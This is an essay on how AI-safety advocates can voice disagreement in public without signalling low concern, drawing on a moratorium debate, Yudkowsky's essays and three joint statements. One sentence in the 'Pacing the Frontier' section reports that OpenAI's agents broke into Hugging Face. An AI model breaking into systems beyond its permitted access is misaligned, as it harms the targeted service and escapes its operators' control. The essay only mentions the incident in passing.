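Suppose a safety advocate supports a county's moratorium on data centres. At a public meeting, the advocate hears another supporter tell the councillors that every email written with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water, and knows that this is wrong.

An advocate who keeps quiet about an ally's outdated figure preserves the alliance and avoids helping the developer. But the developer's lawyer can look up the current figure too, and once the lawyer has corrected the claim, councillors may trust everyone opposing the developer a little less. No advocate can correct every stranger, but silence does more harm when the advocate has signed the leaflet containing the mistake, because people who sign something are vouching for it.

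The advocate could instead talk to the speaker privately afterwards. This spares the speaker embarrassment and may prevent a repeat at the next meeting, but the councillors stay misinformed and don't learn that the advocate cares about accuracy. A private talk also works only when there is somebody to talk to. Masley found that Newsweek and other outlets were still spreading the bottle claim in February 2026, about 17 months after the original article, and by then hundreds of popular videos and images had used it.

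A public correction reaches the people who heard the mistake, and it can earn trust from listeners who expect campaigners to exaggerate. But it also offends an ally and gives the developer a useful quotation. Listeners may also take the advocate for a defender of the industry, much as newcomers could mistake a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for a denial of the danger. Masley says people still look at him as if he were crazy when he disputes the bottle-of-water claim. A headline such as "The AI water issue is fake" makes this worse, because a reader in Newton County has a real water issue. The advocate can limit the damage by giving the accurate complaint along with the correction, for example by saying that emails use very little water but the county should find out how much the data centre will need on the hottest day in August. It also helps if the correction comes from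 someone the audience doesn't suspect. Ren, who worries about AI's water use, is harder to dismiss than a former organiser for effective altruism.

Finally, the advocate can support the moratorium for a different reason. They can tell the councillors that companies are building systems they may not be able to control, and that fewer data centres would slow them down. A commenter on *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argued that people who say AI might kill everyone cause confusion when they refuse to support a data-centre moratorium. Another, on *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, admitted that the opponents' reasoning was "kind of poor" but wanted to join them because they had found a place where they had power.

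This lets the advocate stay honest without starting an argument, but people may go on believing the false number unless the advocate also corrects it. Neighbours may feel that an outsider is using their dispute for another purpose, and they may drop out if the developer promises waterless cooling. The demand also has to serve the advocate's own purpose. A moratorium that only moves the data centre to the next county may protect the first county's water without slowing AI, and an advocate who says it slows AI is also making a weak claim.

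## Proposals for less distancing

Members of the AI safety community have proposed habits for disagreeing with one another in public without persuading newcomers that the danger is small, much as an advocate can correct a false figure at a public meeting and still support a moratorium. Most of the proposals come from essays and forum discussions, and nobody seems to have tested them on the public.

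### Agreement first

A critic who shares an ally's alarm about AI could say so early, give the alarm as much space as it deserves, and then disagree as sharply as they like. Otherwise, newcomers may read a mostly critical review and conclude that the reviewer isn't worried.

One supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrated the problem with a story about prisoners of war. A frightened prisoner tells his friend that he overheard the guards planning to make the prisoners dig a ditch, then shoot them in the back at dawn on Thursday. The friend replies that guards would aim for the head, wouldn't bother with a ditch and would more likely wait until Friday. The friend may be right on every point, but anyone listening would think he didn't expect to be shot.

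The writer who reviewed the book's reviews proposed the Shanghai Communiqué as a model. The United States and China issued it in 1972, after more than 20 years without diplomatic relations. In it, the two governments openly set out their disagreements, including over Taiwan, but built on their shared interest in counterbalancing the Soviet Union. They established full relations seven years later. The writer believes the talks would have failed if the two sides had concentrated on their disagreements. Soares drew a narrower lesson, that people should look for common ground when negotiating with a possible partner but simply say what they believe when addressing the public.

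Soares's reading fits the history better, because diplomats negotiated the communiqué together, while a reviewer and an author never have to agree on a text. The two governments also put off the question of Taiwan, which is still unresolved. People in AI safety could likewise put off deciding whether to halt AI development until it is too late to halt it.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, followed the advice when he replied to a blogger's review of the book. Before explaining what he thought the blogger had got wrong, he wrote that the review "gets the most important part right", praised its good faith and encouraged people to read it.

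The best objection is that opening words of agreement can become a formality that readers skip. Bensinger took MacAskill's remark about the importance of AI takeover for politeness, although MacAskill meant it. A number is harder to mistake for politeness, so a reviewer could write, "I think there's a 20% chance that this kills everyone." A reviewer who puts the chance at 1% should say so rather than open with alarm they don't feel.

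### Separate audiences

Some people propose keeping detailed criticism on specialist forums and speaking more plainly everywhere else. In the argument over the book's reviews, a LessWrong user asked for "just one website" where people could pick every claim apart, and wanted activism on the rest of the internet. Some critics said they already worked this way. One had recommended the book to acquaintances and said that with a larger platform they would have left out all the nitpicking. Another regretted criticising the book's presentation on LessWrong without first saying that they thought the book was correct. They had assumed that readers there already agreed.

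This proposal addresses how fine distinctions can make an urgent danger sound like a puzzle for experts. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum counted nine emails about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each, and pointed out that most voters have only a few minutes for the subject. But the same person wanted the community to exaggerate at first, by announcing that everyone would probably die, then hedge once the public was paying attention. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% would have to lie to do this. A public version can be shorter than the specialist one and still be honest, but it shouldn't be more frightening than what the speaker believes.

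It's also doubtful that anyone can still keep the audiences apart. Anybody can read LessWrong, and outsiders soon quoted the allies' criticism of the book. Some of the best-known criticism was on Twitter, where colleagues and strangers read the same posts. Another LessWrong user suspected that most people write much the same thing on every platform, and thought it unrealistic to expect the world to be more enthusiastic about the book than the site's own users were.

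A writer can prepare for this by assuming that each audience will see what the other was told. Someone can explain more of their reasoning on a forum than on television without worrying that a journalist will compare the two, as long as they give the same 20% estimate in both places. An adviser who sounds alarmed among friends but relaxed in front of a minister has reason to worry about such a comparison.

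### A lower price for joining

Another proposal is to support a book or campaign that one mostly agrees with, even if parts seem wrong. Its supporters often cite Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, which compares two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he had to attend when he was young, members called out their pledges from their seats, and people with nothing to give stayed silent. Years later he emailed an appeal for a new non-profit to programmers, science-fiction fans and other people who prided themselves on thinking independently. Almost at once, some of them posted their reasons for not donating. Others donated, and one sent $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none of the donors told the mailing lists. Each donor therefore saw the objections but no sign that anyone else had given.

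Yudkowsky compares the people on his mailing lists, who hid their support and so led everyone to underestimate it, to members of a cult, who hide their doubts and so lead everyone to overestimate how much the others believe. He argues that a group that tolerates disagreement but not agreement is also irrational, because it too hears only some of its members' honest thoughts. He illustrates how strange open agreement would feel to such a group by describing a conference where people queue at the microphone just to tell the speaker that the talk was brilliant.

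In *Your Price for Joining*, written six days later, Yudkowsky explained why people hold back. In the ultimatum game, an experiment, one player proposes how to split $10, and both players get nothing if the other refuses. Most people refuse offers below 20%. That can be a sensible way to discourage stingy offers when there are two players, but if 50 people each demand a 20% say in how a project works, they are demanding 1,000% between them. Yudkowsky suggests that people who think a project does good on balance shouldn't stay away because of a flaw they wouldn't put in the hours to fix themselves.

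A small change in how much agreement people require before joining a campaign can make a large difference to its size. Suppose 400 people agree with between 60% and 100% of a campaign's platform, spread evenly over that range. If they all require at least 90% agreement, 100 of them join, compared with 300 if they require only 70%. An outsider would think the cause had three times as much support, although nobody had changed their mind about AI.

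Readers of *Your Price for Joining* gave two good reasons to be cautious about joining groups. First, people who join a group can be mocked for anything it does, so staying out is always safer for their reputation. One reader proposed that the community should think less of anyone who makes such unfair attacks. Second, groups can drift or come under the control of the wrong people, and a disagreement that looks minor at first may grow. Another reader answered that new members can steer a group, especially a small one, towards their own views.

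AI safety has its own example of drift. Bensinger's complaint that effective altruists gave early money and talent to two leading AI companies is partly a complaint that they joined too easily. Yudkowsky admits that he writes as someone who has to recruit people, but he accepts that leaders with unconditional support would have little reason to listen. Arnold had defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he didn't want anyone to use the 2009 essay as a moral cudgel against its critics.

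### Speaking only for oneself

People can also give their own view without apologising for anyone else's. A researcher asked about Yudkowsky might say, "I think the chance is about 20%, and here's why," and explain how their views differ only if the questioner wants to know. Listeners then hear an expert's concern without the suggestion that such concern is embarrassing. Soares favours this approach and has said he would rather describe the situation as he sees it than speak for a coalition.

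Andrew Critch, who has worked for years on reducing existential risk, gave an unusually complete example in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20% and supported a pause in developing superintelligence. He also thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much, and he wanted to ban Microsoft from training large AI models. This mix of views is hard to place in any one camp. He thought May 2023 was a bad time for protests against AI companies, but added that the world works better when protesters don't feel silenced by people like him. He thus made his disagreement about timing clear without giving readers a reason to think less of the protesters.

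Speaking only for oneself is difficult because reporters and ministers who have heard of an ally will ask about them, and a researcher who won't answer looks evasive. Silence is also damaging when the ally has done something shocking. In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained far more support by distancing themselves from radical tactics than by endorsing them. A group that spoke only for itself after a firebombing might seem to approve of it. The habit therefore works better when allies disagree about estimates and policies than when one of them has committed a crime.

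### Short joint statements

A joint statement shows agreement in a way that separate opinions can't. It has to be short and general enough for people with different views to sign. Organisers have tried this three times with prominent support, and the table compares the results.

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
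| Request | Treat reducing extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI development |
| Mention of extinction | In the statement | Only in the introduction | None |
| Signatories | Hundreds of academics and business leaders | More than 71,000 people | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies |
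| Notable absence | Meta's executives | Heads of the leading American AI companies | xAI's staff |

The 2023 statement was a single sentence, meant to make concern about AI easier to voice. Its organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed it, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion was easy to form, since some signatories were selling the technology and the statement committed them to nothing. But the statement has remained useful for showing newcomers that experts are worried, and ControlAI still presents it to politicians.

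In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, a much more specific demand than the 2023 statement had made. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. But the company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this time. They had agreed that the danger deserved attention, but the 2023 text was too short to show how little they agreed with other signatories about what to do.

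*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), the employees' letter, won back many company staff. It came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked for the means to slow down together, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

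Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admired this wording because people could sign the letter whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed now. "Pacing" was also a new word, without the history of "pause" or "shutdown". He would have been more explicit about extinction, but thought the drafters had said about as much as they could while keeping so many signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He quoted a first-day count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed at much higher rates.

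News coverage didn't always preserve the careful wording. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's audience that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that they wanted tools to slow it if that became necessary.

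When Amodei and Altman took up the phrase "pace the frontier" in September, David Sacks told them to go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quoted his reply that their companies were the frontier and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He dismissed rival companies as not at the frontier, but accepted that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement and that this had to be considered. He also found a real gap in the letter, which doesn't commit the companies to anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, had raised a similar concern, writing that he wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

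The main objection to joint statements is that people can agree on a sentence and mean very different things by it. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thinks the world is in "a deadly race" and that people must slow it down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities*. He signed too, because he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

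The organisers dealt with this better than their predecessors by publishing 76 personal comments beside the letter. Signatories could state their doubts there without withdrawing their names, and readers who look at the comments can see what the signatories agree on and where they differ. But most people will only see the headline. None of the three texts combines an explicit warning of extinction, a specific demand and the support of the companies' leaders. So far, organisers have had to give up at least one of these to get the others.

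### Rejecting an act without attacking a person

People in the community sometimes have to publicly reject something an ally has done or said. They can criticize the specific act or claim and explain why, without criticizing the ally's character or the cause. PauseAI did this after the attack on Altman's home, when it condemned the violence without withdrawing its warning about AI. The aim is to keep a justified rejection from extending to others associated with the ally.

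The 2026 post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* suggests wording for disputes about speech. It objects to a message in which Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth that the heads of AI companies would throw him away "like used toilet paper" given the chance. The post raises the concern that officials and executives who expect to be enemies will stop looking for agreements that benefit both. It suggests replying that the remark pushes people towards conflict and that there are better ways to resolve the dispute. This reply criticises the remark without questioning Yudkowsky's motives or his views on extinction. But the post also says that activists are especially prone to promoting enmity, and that such activities increase the risk of extinction. This could easily give a newcomer a low opinion of activists in general.

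A commenter on the post distinguished telling people that they are doing something bad from telling them that they are bad. People who are told they are bad may stop listening, and onlookers may decide that there's no point in talking to them. Yann LeCun may be an example. Critch recalls that many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun between roughly 2015 and 2020, and partly blames them for what he considers the declining quality of LeCun's public remarks about AI risk. He regrets not speaking up. This is only Critch's impression, and LeCun may simply find the arguments unconvincing, as LeCun himself says.

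Other commenters thought politeness could distort the truth. One pointed out that the hostility between Altman and Amodei seems to go beyond ordinary competition. Officials whose plans rely on the two men's companies cooperating need to know this, but anyone who avoids talking about hostility would be reluctant to tell them. Another argued that people who build something likely to destroy humanity are enemies, and that nobody will believe a speaker who can't call them enemies is worried. A critic can answer the first objection by reporting what Altman and Amodei have said and done. The second is a deeper disagreement, because someone who sees AI researchers as enemies has little desire to keep them listening.

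### One review, written twice

An invented example shows how much a writer can change without altering any claim about AI. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, and is reviewing a book whose author puts it at 95%. The reviewer might write:

> I'm no doomer, and parts of this book made me wince. The author puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 95%. That figure depends on AI improving too suddenly for anyone to learn from its failures, but I expect gradual progress. The author wants a worldwide ban, while I would make companies show that a system is safe before they build it. I still put the chance at 20%, and I think the companies are taking an unacceptable risk.

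The same reviewer could write:

> I think superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and I think the companies are taking an unacceptable risk. The author puts the chance at 95%. That figure depends on AI improving too suddenly for anyone to learn from its failures, and I expect gradual progress. The author wants a worldwide ban, whereas I would make companies show that a system is safe before they build it.

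The second version keeps both estimates, the objection about speed, and the disagreement over a ban. It moves the reviewer's alarm from the end to the beginning and drops the opening sentence about the reviewer's identity and feelings. Someone who reads only the first two sentences now learns that two people who disagree are both very worried, rather than that a sensible person finds the book embarrassing.

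The first version may still work better on readers who already dislike the author and want to know that the reviewer is different. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of a few thousand people to read each version, then asking how dangerous they think AI is, how dangerous they think the reviewer considers it, and how much they trust the reviewer.

### Pressure to conform

Allies could start enforcing all these habits as rules, and people would then hide mistakes to avoid seeming disloyal. Yudkowsky describes this process in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. A respected leader speaks, many others agree, and doubters keep quiet or leave, so the people who remain agree even more. One commenter on *The title is reasonable* insisted that nobody should feel pressured to hide that the book had failed to convince them.

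An example with invented numbers shows how such pressure could keep the public from learning about mistakes. Suppose ten experts review an influential book that contains a serious mistake, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. If everyone who notices says so, the chance that the public hears about the mistake is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If half of them stay quiet out of loyalty, it falls to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If only one in ten speaks up, it is 26%. If the mistake is that the book exaggerates the danger, the reviewers most likely to notice it are also under the most pressure to stay quiet.

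If reviewers state their agreement first, all ten can still report the mistake, as long as they are free to go on to criticize the book as much as they think it deserves. Speaking only for oneself is even safer, because it relies on people saying what they think. Rejecting a claim without attacking its author may even reveal more mistakes, since authors find it easier to concede a point to someone who hasn't insulted them. Specialist forums preserve the correction, but the minister who reads only the public version may not see it.

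The proposal that people require less agreement before joining an effort is the most open to this objection, because it asks them to endorse claims they doubt. Joint statements carry the same risk when colleagues or employers notice who hasn't signed. Supporters can reduce the risk by publishing their reservations along with their support, as Sawyer did. Organisers can help by providing a place to publish those reservations and by accepting refusals without asking for an explanation.
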